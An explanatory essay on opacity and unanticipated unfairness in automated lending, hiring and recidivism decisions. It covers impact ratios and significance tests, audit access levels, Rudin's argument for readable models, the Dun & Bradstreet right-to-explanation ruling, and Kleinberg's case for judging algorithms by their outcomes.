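# Opaque Algorithms and Unanticipated Unfairness in Automated Decisions

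## Automated decisions, opacity and how unfairness is measured

An automated decision is a decision about a person that software makes, or largely settles by producing a score or a recommendation. Banks use such software to assess mortgage applications, landlords to screen prospective tenants, and employers to evaluate résumés and tests. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than 90% of US employers screen or rank applicants with algorithms. Many of these systems are opaque, meaning that the people they affect, or even the people who run them, cannot tell how a decision was made. Some have also treated groups unfairly in ways their designers did not predict. Opacity and unanticipated unfairness often occur together, but they are separate problems, as the example of an imaginary bank shows.

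*The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, a handbook chapter by Bostrom, a philosopher, and Yudkowsky, an AI researcher, describes a hypothetical bank that uses a machine learning algorithm to recommend mortgage applications for approval. A rejected applicant sues for racial discrimination. The bank replies that discrimination is impossible because it deliberately withholds applicants' race from the algorithm, which was part of the reason for installing it. Yet the approval rate for black applicants keeps falling. Someone then submits ten genuine applications that a separate panel of human judges rated about equally qualified, and the algorithm approves the white applicants and rejects the black applicants.

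Ten applications are stronger evidence than they seem. Bostrom and Yudkowsky do not give the racial split, so suppose five of the applicants were white. There are 252 ways to distribute five approvals among ten people, and only one gives them all to the white applicants, so random approvals would produce that result less than once in 200 tries. The bank has a real problem, and the fact that it did not give the algorithm anyone's race does not explain it.

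Bostrom and Yudkowsky suggest that the unfairness might have arisen because the algorithm used address information, and so marked down people who were born in or had once lived in poor areas. Address would then be a proxy, an input that carries information about a protected attribute that the model never receives. Protected attributes are characteristics, such as race or sex, on which the law restricts unequal treatment.

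The bank's precaution probably helped the discrimination go unnoticed, since a lender that believes discrimination is impossible has little reason to look for it. The type of model also matters. Bostrom and Yudkowsky think that with a complicated neural network, it may be nearly impossible to learn why, or even how, the algorithm sorts applicants by race.

The approval statistics and the ten matched applications both revealed the gap without anyone reading the model. Reading the model would also show what caused the gap, and Bostrom and Yudkowsky expect this to be feasible with something like a decision tree. Much of the disagreement over opaque algorithms is about how far society can rely on detecting unfairness without explaining it.

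### From past cases to a decision

A bank's lending model can use applicants' addresses even if nobody at the bank writes a rule about them. The bank trains the model on old loans, using inputs such as income, credit history and address, along with a record of whether each borrower repaid. Repayment is the target, the measurable quantity that the model is trained to predict. A learning algorithm searches for a formula that turns the inputs into a number close to the actual outcome. The least-squares method does this by minimizing the total of the squared errors. If repayment counts as 1 and default as 0, a formula that gives 0.8 to someone who repaid adds 0.04 to the total, and one that gives 0.8 to someone who defaulted adds 0.64. The algorithm adjusts the formula until the total stops shrinking. If addresses helped to predict repayment among the old loans, the finished formula will put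 weight on them.

For a new applicant, the formula produces a score, roughly an estimate of the chance of repayment. To turn scores into decisions, the bank picks a threshold, approves everyone above it and rejects everyone below. *Classification*, a chapter of Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan's textbook on fairness and machine learning, shows that with the best possible score, a threshold of one half produces the fewest errors. That threshold is right only if approving someone who defaults costs the bank as much as rejecting someone who would have repaid. A bank that loses more on a default than it earns on a good loan will set a higher threshold. The choice of threshold is therefore a human judgment about costs, and changing it can affect some groups' approval rates more than others'.

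The hiring vendor pymetrics, whose records Bommasani and colleagues obtained, built its system along these lines. Applicants played 12 or 16 online games that measured traits such as processing speed and willingness to take risks. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish the gameplay of at least 50 current employees in the role from that of random people in its database. The model was therefore trained to find applicants who resembled current employees, which is not quite the same as finding people who would be good at the job. Each applicant received a score between 0 and 1, with scores above 0.5 labeled "recommend" and scores below it "do not recommend". About 42% of applications were labeled "do not recommend". Because the average position drew 2,404 applications, a hiring manager was unlikely to look at these again, so in practice the software's recommendation decided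 the outcome for most of the people it turned down.

The same mechanics undermine the bank's defence. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan note that, when they were writing, visiting Pinterest had a small statistical correlation with being female in the United States. One such clue barely helps in guessing a person's gender, but a browsing history contains many, and together they allow a fairly accurate guess. If training would have put weight on a protected attribute and the developer deletes that column, training on the remaining columns can produce an essentially equivalent model.

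### Three kinds of opacity

The sociologist Jenna Burrell distinguished three kinds of opacity that people had often treated as one, according to the blog Philosophical Disquisitions (2016), which summarized her paper.

The simplest form of opacity is secrecy, where the owner of a system deliberately hides how it works, usually to protect a business. Bommasani and colleagues could study the pymetrics models only under non-disclosure agreements that covered proprietary company information. Someone who fails the pymetrics games and wants to know why doesn't have that access.

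Lack of technical literacy is a separate obstacle. If the imaginary bank used a decision tree and published all of its code, a programmer could trace the path from an old address to a rejection, but most rejected applicants still would not understand the decision.

The last kind of opacity comes from the complexity of learned models at scale, and it affects experts too. An engineer with complete access to the bank's neural network can print out every number in it and still be unable to say what made the difference for a particular applicant, because no single number means much on its own. Nine US federal agencies acknowledged in the Justice Department's *Joint Statement on Enforcement of Civil Rights, Fair Competition, Consumer Protection* (2024) that the internal workings of many automated systems are unclear to most people and, in some cases, to the developer. It is less clear which features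 of neural networks cause this opacity. *On the Opacity of Deep Neural Networks* (Søgaard, 2024) examines which of five common properties of these networks are sufficient for which kinds of opacity.

These kinds of opacity need different remedies. A court order can end secrecy, and a hired expert can make up for an applicant's lack of training, but neither will make a very large network understandable.

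A system can also be unfair without being opaque. The body mass index is a person's weight in kilograms divided by the square of their height in metres. Anyone can compute it and see what goes into it. Yet it tends to overstate risk for taller people because of how the formula scales with height, as Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan point out. Using a threshold of 30 to decide who is at risk of diabetes will place more of the mistakes on one group than another. A readable formula makes such a flaw easier to diagnose, but someone still has to look for it.

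### Unforeseen and unforeseeable

Unfairness is unanticipated, or unforeseen, when the designers did not predict it. Calling it unforeseeable is a much stronger claim, that no reasonable check before use would have revealed it. Companies have an obvious interest in presenting unforeseen unfairness as unforeseeable.

The imaginary bank did not foresee its problem, but it very likely could have, because the test that exposed the gap took only ten applications and a panel of judges, and the bank could have run it the week before launch. However, the approval rate for black applicants in the story drops steadily, and Bostrom and Yudkowsky do not explain why. The bank may have kept retraining the model on newer loans, or different people may have begun to apply. In either case, a test before launch might have found no gap and been out of date within a year. It would then be reasonable to expect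 the bank to repeat the test. What counts as reasonable will depend on what the test costs, how much is at stake for applicants and what people in the field already knew.

Often they already knew about a kind of problem but not a particular instance of it. Elsewhere in their chapter, Bostrom and Yudkowsky discuss a useful example, Deep Blue, the chess program that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov. Its programmers could not predict its moves. If they had simply entered the moves they thought best, the program could not have played better chess than they did. But they were confident, with good reason, that its moves would tend to lead to won games.

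A lender's developers are in a similar position. They can say that a model trained on decades of lending records, including addresses, is likely to pick up information about race, but they can't say in advance which neighbourhood will lower which applicant's score. The comparison with Deep Blue is limited, because its programmers designed it to win and anyone could check whether it did. Developers who neither set equal treatment as a goal nor measured it have no comparable grounds for confidence that their system will treat people equally.

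By April 2024, the Justice Department and the eight other agencies had listed the general kinds of problem in their joint statement: unrepresentative data, data that carry historical bias, inputs that correlate with protected groups, opacity, and developers who misjudge where and how customers will use a product. Bostrom and Yudkowsky had sketched the address problem years earlier and added that something like it might already be happening. So it is hard to argue that proxy discrimination in lending, as a kind of problem, could surprise a careful designer today, though a specific case still might.

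### Measuring a gap between groups

The most common measure of unfairness, the impact ratio, requires only counting. A group's selection rate is the share of its applicants who receive the favourable decision, and its impact ratio is that rate divided by the rate of the group with the highest rate. The US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC, 1978), which enforces employment discrimination law, adopted the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures along with other federal agencies. Under the guidelines' four-fifths rule, a ratio below 0.8 generally counts as evidence of adverse impact.

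In the EEOC's *Questions & Answers* on the guidelines, an employer hires 60% of white applicants, 51% of black applicants, 48% of Hispanic applicants and 45% of American Indian applicants. Measured against the white rate, the impact ratios are 0.85, 0.80 and 0.75, so only the ratio for American Indians falls below the four-fifths threshold. The agencies call the rule a rule of thumb for directing their attention to serious gaps. They say it is not a legal definition and does not permit up to 20% discrimination. An employer can still act unlawfully with a ratio of 0.85 or have an innocent explanation for a ratio of 0.75.

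Chance is the most common innocent explanation. In another of the EEOC's examples, an employer hires 16 of 80 white applicants (20%) and 3 of 20 black applicants (15%). The ratio of the rates is 0.75, which fails the four-fifths rule. But if the employer had hired one more black applicant in place of a white one, the black rate would have been 20% and the white rate just under 19%. Because a single hire could reverse the result, the agencies would not infer adverse impact from these figures alone.

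A two-sample test of proportions deals with this by asking how surprising the gap would be if the two groups really had the same chance of selection. Take groups of size $n_1$ and $n_2$ with selection rates $s_1$ and $s_2$. First pool everyone to get the overall selection rate $p$. Then divide the gap between the groups by the amount of random variation to expect in it:

$$z = \frac{s_1 - s_2}{\sqrt{p(1-p)\left(\frac{1}{n_1}+\frac{1}{n_2}\right)}}$$

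A value of 1.96 or more, in either direction, would occur by chance about one time in twenty. By convention, statisticians call a gap this large significant.

Suppose an employer selects 100 of 200 men and 70 of 200 women. The selection rates are 0.50 and 0.35, so the impact ratio is 0.70. Overall the employer selected 170 of 400 people, which makes $p$ equal to 0.425. The expected random variation is the square root of 0.425 × 0.575 × (1/200 + 1/200), or about 0.049. The gap of 0.15 is about 3.0 times as large, well past 1.96. The example fails the four-fifths rule, and luck is a poor explanation for it. The size of the groups matters a great deal, as two variations show:

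| Men selected | Women selected | Impact ratio | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 of 20 | 7 of 20 | 0.70 | 0.96 |
| 100 of 200 | 70 of 200 | 0.70 | 3.03 |
| 5,000 of 10,000 | 4,700 of 10,000 | 0.94 | 4.24 |

Bommasani and colleagues count adverse impact only where the ratio is below 0.8 and z is at least 1.96. Only the middle row meets both conditions. The gap in the top row could easily be due to chance. The gap in the bottom row is almost certainly real but small.

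When a screen lets nearly everyone through, the ratio of selection rates can hide a large relative difference in rejection rates. The EEOC gives the example of an employer who rejects anyone with an arrest record, and supposes that this excludes 10% of Hispanic applicants and 4% of other white applicants. The selection rates are then 90% and 96%, and their ratio of about 0.94 easily passes the four-fifths rule. Yet Hispanic applicants are two and a half times as likely to be rejected, and the agencies would treat the policy as having an adverse impact.

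Selection rates also don't show whether decisions were correct, so auditors compare predictions with what actually happened. Suppose a model flags loan applicants it predicts will default, so a "positive" counts against the applicant. Of 1,000 applicants, 100 would default. The model flags 150 people, including 60 of those 100. The false positive rate, which is the share of good borrowers wrongly flagged, is 90 out of 900, or 10%. Precision, which is the share of flagged people who would default, is 60 out of 150, or 40%. A reliable borrower worried about wrongful rejection would look mainly at the false positive rate, while a loan officer deciding how far to trust a flag would look mainly at precision.

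An auditor can compute either figure for each group and compare the results. However, Long (2020) notes in *Fairness in machine learning* that it is usually impossible to equalise false positive rates while also keeping scores calibrated, meaning that a given score indicates the same risk in every group. A bank that rejects an applicant also never finds out whether that person would have repaid, so the false positive rate is often a guess. Selection rates require only the decisions and each applicant's group, but the group is not always recorded. About 60% of the applicants in the pymetrics data had no recorded race.

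### Unlawful effects and the auditor's access

Discrimination law has two routes to liability, and the bank's defence addresses only one of them. Disparate treatment is intentional discrimination, which means treating people differently because of a protected attribute. Under the doctrine of disparate impact, a practice can be unlawful for its effect on a group even if nobody meant any harm. In US employment law, this doctrine goes back to the Supreme Court's unanimous decision in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971). Under the EEOC's guidelines, a selection procedure with an adverse impact counts as discriminatory unless the employer validates it, for instance with data showing that it predicts job performance. Where two procedures are about equally valid, the employer should use the one with the smaller impact. Testing claims under the guidelines rest on statistics, and no one alleges intent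 in them, according to *The Uniform Guidelines on Employment Selection Procedures*, an article from SIOP, the professional society for industrial psychologists. Burrows (2026), a former chair of the EEOC, argues in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* that the doctrine suits AI screening well because it judges any device by whether it measures what the job requires. The doctrine is under heavy pressure, however. DLA Piper's *US federal* bulletin reports that the Justice Department now holds that disparate-impact guidelines under the employment statute are unconstitutional.

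How much an auditor can find out depends on access. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, describe the main levels. With black-box access, an auditor can only submit inputs and study the outputs. White-box access also reveals the model's parameters and internal values, and grey-box access reveals some of them. Casper and colleagues add "outside-the-box" access, which covers training data, documentation and the developer's own test results. The distinction matters because white-box access typically does not include the training data, according to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024). That paper treats black-box access as the minimum for any audit, since it shows how the actual system behaves. The bank's critics needed only black-box access for their ten matched applications. Tracing the rejections to old addresses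 required looking inside the model, and finding out why addresses carried so much weight would probably require the old loan files as well.

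## The case for using only models that people can read

The simplest remedy for opaque models is to avoid using them. Bostrom and Yudkowsky want algorithms that take over social decisions to be "transparent to inspection". They imagine an applicant with seemingly excellent finances whom every bank in the world rejects, for reasons nobody can discover even in principle. In *The Black Box Society* (2015), the law professor Frank Pasquale makes the more political complaint that companies that score people's credit and reputation collect more and more information about them while keeping the calculations secret, so the public can't tell when a score rests on false or biased data.

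Rudin (2018) gives the most developed version of this view in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*. Rudin, a computer scientist, argues that for decisions about matters like parole or medical care, organisations should build readable models instead of building opaque ones and explaining them afterwards. A readable model, in her sense, is one the designer has restricted in form so that people can follow it, for instance by allowing it only a few inputs. She doesn't think one definition of readability can fit every field.

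There are three separate arguments for using only models that people can read. When people can read a model, inspectors can find the cause of unfairness, individuals can contest decisions, and errors in the inputs become visible. All three arguments are easier to judge with a real model as an example.

### A rule list for predicting rearrest

Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, trained a model on records from Broward County, Florida, to predict whether a defendant would be arrested again within two years. Rudin was one of the team. This is the whole model:

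1. If the person is male and 18 to 20 years old, predict rearrest.
2. Otherwise, if the person is 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict rearrest.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict rearrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no rearrest.

A reader applies the model by starting at the top and stopping at the first line that fits. A woman of 22 with two prior offences doesn't fit line 1 but does fit line 2, so the model predicts rearrest. At 24, with the same record, she would get the opposite prediction. The model predicts rearrest for a man of 19 with no record, but not for a woman of 19 with three prior offences. A defence lawyer can see without any statistics that the first line uses sex, a protected attribute, and can object to it.

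No person wrote these rules. A program called CORELS chose them by looking for the list with the lowest value of

$$\text{share of past cases misclassified} + \lambda \times \text{number of rules}$$

Here $\lambda$ is the penalty for each rule in the list. If it is 0.01, an extra rule is worth adding only if it reduces the error by at least one percentage point. Checking every possible list would take far too long, so CORELS builds lists from the top and abandons any beginning that can't lead to a better list than the best found so far. Suppose the best complete list so far has a total of 0.36, and the first two rules of another list misclassify 35% of all cases. That list's total can't fall below 0.35 + 0.02 = 0.37, because later rules never affect people whom earlier rules have already classified. The program therefore discards every list that begins with those two rules. Once it has checked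 or discarded every list, the best one it found is provably the best of its kind on the training data. Angelino and colleagues report that CORELS generally finds this list in seconds and proves it optimal within about ten minutes.

On the Broward data, the rule list was about as accurate as COMPAS, a proprietary risk score that US courts and parole boards use and that draws on more than 130 factors. However, the rule list probably does not remedy unequal errors. Rudin reports that its false positive rate is similar to that of COMPAS, and critics had called COMPAS racially biased partly because COMPAS's rate differed between black and white defendants.

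### Causes, challenges and typing errors

A reader of the rule list can at least see where unequal errors are likely to come from. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018), in *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*, note that black people in the Broward data tend to be younger than white people, and that both age and criminal history correlate with race. They found that a model using only age is as unfair as COMPAS by the measure its best-known critics chose. Rules about age and prior offences will therefore flag more black defendants, and people can argue about whether to keep those rules. Outsiders have had to guess at the formula COMPAS uses. Rudin also points out that COMPAS ignores the seriousness of the current charge, which judges are supposed to weigh themselves. She suspects that many judges don't know about this omission, which they could see in a readable model.

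The case of Glenn Rodríguez shows how a secret formula can make a decision hard to contest. Rodríguez, a prisoner, lost his chance of parole because of a miscalculated COMPAS score. He noticed the error on his form only afterwards. He could prove that the entry was wrong, but he couldn't show that it had affected his score, because the formula was secret. Rudin and colleagues conclude that letting people check their data is not enough, and this case supports their conclusion. With the rule list, Rodríguez could have redone the calculation in a few seconds.

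The argument about typing errors is weaker than it seems, because it favors short models whether or not anyone can read them. If clerks get 1% of entries wrong at random, a form with 130 entries has about a 73% chance of containing at least one mistake, while a form with three entries has about a 3% chance. A short secret formula would have just as few errors, though outsiders would struggle to catch them. Each error in a short model may also matter more. Rudin and colleagues describe a California case in which someone mistyped a defendant's criminal history into a simple, transparent scoring system, and nobody caught the mistake, although anyone could have. The defendant went free before trial and murdered a bystander.

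### Explaining an opaque model afterwards

Many developers prefer to keep an opaque model and explain it, often by training a simpler model to imitate it and then reading the imitation. Rudin objects that the imitation must be wrong somewhere, since a perfect one would make the original unnecessary. If the two agree 90% of the time, a tenth of the explanations are wrong, and she concludes that nobody can trust the explanations or the original. Her conclusion is too strong for a developer who only wants a rough picture of what the model does, but it seems right for a rejected applicant, who can't tell whether the explanation of his own case is one of the wrong ones.

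Even an imitation that matches the original's outputs can misstate its reasons. Suppose an opaque model predicts rearrest from age and criminal history alone. Because both correlate with race, an imitation that has access to race could match the predictions fairly well by predicting that black defendants will be rearrested. A defendant would then read that the model flagged him because he is black, when it used only his age and criminal history. An imitation can also leave out a factor that the model does use, which is more dangerous for anyone looking for discrimination. For example, an imitation of the imaginary bank's model could match most of its decisions by relying on income, which would hide the model's use of old addresses.

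Other kinds of explanation leave out too much. A saliency map highlights the parts of an image that a neural network used, but not how it used them. Rudin shows two such maps for one photograph of a dog, one with the evidence for a Siberian husky and the other with the evidence for a flute, and they look almost the same. A counterfactual explanation gives a small change that would have reversed the decision, such as having $1,000 less debt. This is useful to someone who wants to reapply, but the smallest change can differ from person to person, and the explanation is hard to combine with facts that aren't in the database.

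Readable models can mislead too, though less badly. *No silver bullet*, an article on how well people understand such models, argues that explanations people read off a decision tree or rule list by hand can be full of redundant conditions. For example, a 30-year-old woman with five prior offences who read down the rule list would explain her prediction by saying that she isn't a man under 21, isn't between 21 and 23 with two or three offences, and has more than three offences. Only the last condition matters, because the list predicts rearrest for everyone with more than three offences. Such redundancies are hard to spot by eye in a large tree, but a computer can remove them quickly.

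### Many models that are nearly equal

Rudin expects accurate models that people can read to exist because a limited amount of data can't single out one best model. Many different models will predict almost equally well, and she calls this collection the Rashomon set. The larger and more varied it is, the more likely it is to contain a simple model. She presents this as a theory that would explain her experience, not as a proven rule.

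Rudin and colleagues ran an experiment that shows how close such models can be. They trained four types of model to reproduce the COMPAS scores of Broward defendants, after subtracting their estimate of the part that depends on age. They trained each type twice, with and without race as an input. The figures are typical errors (root mean square), so lower is better:

| Type of model | Error with race | Error without race |
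|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.562 | 0.572 |
| Random forest | 0.524 | 0.533 |
| Boosted decision trees | 0.506 | 0.520 |
| Support vector machine | 0.514 | 0.522 |

Leaving out race raised the error by less than 3% in every row. So for each model that used race, another did almost as well without it, and an outsider who sees only the scores can't tell which one COMPAS resembles. But most of these models are opaque, so while the experiment is good evidence that near-equal models are common, it doesn't establish that one of them will be readable. The rule list is better evidence of that, but only for one dataset.

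Models with nearly equal accuracy can still treat individuals very differently. If two lending models are each right about 800 of 1,000 applicants but make their mistakes on different people, they disagree about 400 applicants. One might make most of its mistakes on black applicants and the other might not, even though their overall accuracy is identical. Rudin notes that a small change to the data or the algorithm can produce a completely different but equally accurate model. Which applicants a bank wrongly rejects may therefore depend on an accident of training that nobody at the bank noticed. The EEOC's preference for the less harmful of two equally valid procedures only helps if a less harmful one exists. A large Rashomon set makes that more likely, but someone still has to search for it.

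### What readability costs in accuracy

Rudin calls it a myth that accuracy and readability must conflict. Her claim is mainly about structured data, such as tables whose columns have a natural meaning like age or income. When she worked on predicting electrical failures in New York City, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. The main gains came from understanding the results and correcting the data. In a 2018 credit-scoring competition, FICO asked entrants to build a black box and then explain it. One team instead submitted a readable model, which performed as well as the black boxes and won a prize.

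Other evidence on credit is less favourable to her. *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations* (2026) uses as its baseline a 2015 comparison of 41 methods, in which ensembles (combinations of many models) consistently gained 3 to 5 points of AUC. AUC measures how often a model ranks a randomly chosen defaulter as riskier than a randomly chosen borrower who repays, so the gain amounts to 3 to 5 more correct rankings in every 100 pairs. A large lender would care about that. But the paper also reports that logistic regression, whose weights people can read directly, remains the standard in regulated retail lending, so lenders there evidently accept less accurate rankings.

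Recent comparisons on other tabular datasets suggest that readable models perform worse than opaque ones, though often only slightly. Neural networks and boosted trees fill the first 15 places on the leaderboard of *TabArena* (2025), a benchmark for tabular data, although a ranking doesn't show how much their lead would matter in practice. *Gradient Boosted Risk Scores* (2026) presents a method for producing point scores that a person can add up by hand, in many cases with minimal loss of performance compared with opaque boosted models. The neural network in *XNNTab* (2025), which has readable components, matched all the baseline black boxes on two datasets and beat simpler readable models on nearly all the datasets tested, which suggests that the simpler models had been losing some performance. In an earlier study of 16 drug-research tasks, reviewed in *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability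 and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025), the loss of performance from using readable models was limited.

A company that tries one readable model and gives up has done little to show that no readable model would work. Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, tested 16 readable methods on 216 real datasets. They found that for yes-or-no predictions no method was reliably the best, and that a dataset's characteristics gave little guidance on which to choose. They didn't test black boxes, so their results can't settle whether readable models are as accurate. Some supposedly readable models are also unreadable in practice. Koike (2026), in *BAM*, observes that certain widely used additive models, which sum a separate contribution from each input or pair of inputs, learn curves so irregular that practitioners can't check them against what they know.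 Koike's simpler version came close to their accuracy on six benchmarks.

The accuracy objection is strongest in medicine. *Stop comparing spells*, which defends readable methods, imagines two models that predict cardiac arrest in intensive care. The readable one catches 75% of cases and the opaque one 85%, so among 1,000 patients about to have an arrest, the opaque model would catch 100 more. *Interpretable machine learning for genomics* cites the argument that doctors must use whatever gives the best results on average, opaque or not. This is hard to answer if the gap is real. However, the example leaves out false alarms. The readable model could also catch 85% by flagging more patients, and whether that is acceptable depends on how many extra alarms staff would have to handle. *Stop comparing spells* also replies that such gaps often exist because too little was invested in the readable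 model.

The claim is much weaker outside tables. According to *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026), deep neural networks are generally the best models where data is plentiful, while additive models remain competitive on tables, particularly small ones. Rudin describes image networks that classify a bird by comparing its head or throat with typical training examples, and that perform about as well as the networks they were based on. Large language models have no such readable substitute, so a rule that allowed only readable models would in effect ban systems that rely on them. For example, a system that reads a résumé as free text has no column for years of experience. An employer could have a language model extract that figure for a simple scorecard, but the extraction itself would be opaque.

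### The right to an explanation

Rudin proposes two rules that are more modest than a ban. She suggests that for certain high-stakes decisions, nobody should deploy a black box when a readable model performs equally well. A weaker rule would require anyone introducing a black box to report how accurate readable models are on the same task. The weaker rule would force companies to try readable models, and it seems to fit the evidence better because the evidence varies so much from case to case.

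Europe's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) instead entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" when a fully automated decision significantly affects them. Lawyers disagreed for years over whether this was a right to an explanation, and Rudin complained that it was unclear whether an explanation had to be accurate. The Court of Justice of the European Union answered much of this in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* in February 2025.

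A mobile phone operator refused a woman, called CK in the judgment, a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit company Dun & Bradstreet rated her as not creditworthy. Austria's data protection authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet to explain the assessment. The company appealed, citing trade secrets, and lost in 2019, but it gave her no further information. She had learned only her score and that the company had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". The Vienna court that later took up the case noticed that the information the company had given CK actually showed her to have very good credit.

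The Court of Justice held that CK had a genuine right to an explanation. The company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that she can understand which of her data it used and how. It must do this even if the procedure is complex, but giving her a complicated formula isn't enough, because most people couldn't understand it. The judges suggested that telling her how much different data would have changed the result might be enough.

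This gives people who hold this view part of what they want. The words "actually applied" should make it harder to pass off a loose imitation as an explanation, and CK's case shows why that matters. However, a company can keep its opaque model, and the suggested form of explanation is close to the counterfactual kind that Rudin finds inadequate. The right also belongs to individuals, so CK may learn that her address counted against her, but she won't learn whether the model rejects immigrants twice as often as other people. Finding group unfairness would require many people to pool their explanations, or an authority with access to all of them.

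### Trade secrets, gaming, privacy and human judges

Companies object that readable models give away their property. Rudin accepts that nobody could charge much for a three-line rule list and sees this as the main obstacle to her view. She proposes paying developers a lump sum and then publishing the model. The Court of Justice requires a company that claims a trade secret to show the information to a court or regulator, which decides how much of it the person affected by the decision may see. It also ruled that national law can't automatically favour trade secrets, as Austria's generally did.

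Publishing a model may also help people to game it. Rudin replies that a well-designed score should reward real improvement, so that people raise their credit scores by becoming better borrowers. This works only for some inputs. *Algorithmic Decision-Making Based on Machine Learning from Big Data* (de Laat, 2017) distinguishes changes that improve the outcome from changes that only improve the score. A hotel that learns that guests rate cleanliness will clean its rooms, which is what guests want. But if a lender's model merely uses credit card habits to predict default, applicants can drop their cards without becoming more reliable. The Broward rules are fairly safe from gaming, since people cannot change their age or erase their prior offences.

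The privacy objection is mostly about training data, since publishing it could expose people's records. A short rule list reveals nobody's records, so privacy is a reason to restrict access to the data but not to hide the model. Because of combined concerns about privacy, gaming and trade secrets, de Laat would normally give full access only to oversight bodies, while individuals would receive explanations of decisions about them. Inspectors would keep much of their ability to find causes, but the public would have to trust them.

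The last objection is that people are opaque too. The philosopher John Zerilli and his co-authors have argued that critics of algorithms often apply a double standard. A judge can't describe the workings of her own brain, and courts accept reasons in everyday terms, so it seems unfair to demand more of software. Bostrom and Yudkowsky's chapter suggests one reply. They argue that an algorithm that takes over work from people inherits what society already expects of those people, including responsibility and predictability. By that reasoning, though, fairness might require only an explanation as good as a conscientious official's, not a fully readable model. Other philosophers, including Mario Günther and Atoosa Kasirzadeh, reply that some situations justify a higher standard for algorithms. One plausible reason is scale, since a prejudiced loan officer affects the applicants who come to one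 desk, while a flawed model can repeat the same mistake at every branch. Another is that the higher standard is often practical for algorithms. A bank can't read a loan officer's brain, but for many decisions based on tables it can use a readable model and lose little accuracy.

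## The case for judging algorithms by their outcomes

People's inability to explain their own judgments also makes discrimination harder to prove. In *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms*, Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2019) argue that algorithms are easier to examine than people, even when nobody can read them. They accept that reading a model's code won't reveal what the model will do, and that someone has to run it to find out. But investigators can run it as often as they like and inspect the data that went into it, so discrimination should be easier to prove when an algorithm makes the decision.

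A manager accused of favouring men can lie about it, or may be unaware of the bias. Kleinberg and colleagues cite experiments in which people were less likely to help a stranger when others were present. Participants later insisted, however they were asked, that the others had not influenced them. A manager who says that an applicant's sex made no difference may likewise be sincere but wrong. Hiring records often don't show whether it did either. If a firm has hired ten people for a job in five years and twenty qualifications might be relevant, there are too few similar applicants to compare.

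### Rerunning a decision

Kleinberg and colleagues distinguish two programs that people often treat as one. The trainer is the learning procedure that produces a formula from past cases, and the screener is that formula, which scores new applicants.

An investigator can easily test the screening algorithm by changing one entry in a rejected application and submitting it again. If a new address turns the rejection into an approval, the address made the difference. Nobody can do this with a loan officer, who remembers the first application and can only guess what he would have decided had the address been different.

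The trainer takes more work to examine, but Kleinberg and colleagues think discrimination enters there, through human choices about the target, the inputs and the training procedure, including which past cases to use. They show that investigators can work out how much of a gap between groups comes from each choice. The rest reflects differences that arose before the decision, such as those caused by unequal schools.

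Suppose a firm trains a model to predict hours at work, and the model recommends 50% of men and 35% of women for a sales job. Investigators retrain it to predict sales, and the gap falls from 15 points to 8. They add each applicant's past sales results, which the firm had but did not use, and the gap falls to 5. Training on a broader sample of past employees changes nothing. The choice of target accounts for seven points of the original gap and the missing inputs for three, which leaves five. A court can ask why the firm chose to predict hours rather than sales, and old performance reviews will show whether it really valued hours.

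Investigators can use the same materials to look for tampering. They can train their own model on the firm's data, and if it predicts the target much better than the firm's model does, the firm either did poor work or did something it hasn't disclosed. They can also give the trainer invented records in which black workers outperform white ones. If the resulting model still ranks white applicants first, something is wrong.

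Kleinberg and colleagues point out a serious weakness in this approach, which they call the selective labels problem. A firm knows how well people perform only if it hired them. If a manager feels threatened by capable women and hires women only if they interviewed badly, the firm's records will show women doing worse than men with the same qualifications. Every model trained on those records will repeat the error. Without data from elsewhere, investigators would probably mistake the manager's discrimination for a real difference between men and women.

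Software can reveal bias in earlier human decisions. In the 1980s a British medical school built a program to sort applications, using the files of earlier applicants whom staff had accepted or rejected. The staff's separate judgments had never amounted to a rule that anyone could test. The program discriminated against women and people with an immigrant background. Zuiderveen Borgesius (2018), in *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making*, a study for the Council of Europe, concludes that the staff had apparently been biased in the same way.

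Outcome tests also let us compare software with the people it would replace. In earlier work on pretrial release in New York, Kleinberg and some of the same colleagues found that an algorithm could distinguish high-risk from low-risk defendants better than judges did. With it, the city could in principle have jailed 42% fewer people with no increase in crime, and black and Hispanic defendants would have benefited most. An algorithm with a racial gap could therefore still improve on the judges' decisions.

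Judging algorithms by their outcomes requires records. Kleinberg and colleagues want the law to make firms keep their training data and models for inspection, and they warn that without such safeguards discrimination could become even harder to detect. Systems that retrain constantly, such as those that place online adverts, may leave no old version to examine. On the cost of keeping records, they note that after the 2008 financial crisis the United States required records of every transaction in the $400 trillion swaps market. That is a fair answer for large firms, but it helps less with a public agency that buys its software from a vendor and never had the training data.

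### From paired résumés to audits of software

Testing decisions from outside is older than machine learning. In the 1970s, economists at the US Department of Housing and Urban Development developed audit studies to detect racial discrimination in housing, as Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues recount in *Auditing Algorithms* (2014). Some studies sent pairs of actors to apply in person, but two actors always differ in more than race. Written applications avoid this problem. The economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent employers in Boston and Chicago invented résumés that were identical except for the names, half of them typically white and half typically black. The résumés with white names drew 50% more callbacks.

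The résumé study is strong evidence about employers in general, but it can't show that a particular firm rejected a particular applicant because of race. With software, an auditor can get much closer by submitting one résumé under hundreds of names. Most scoring models always give the same input the same score, so any difference in their scores must come from the name.

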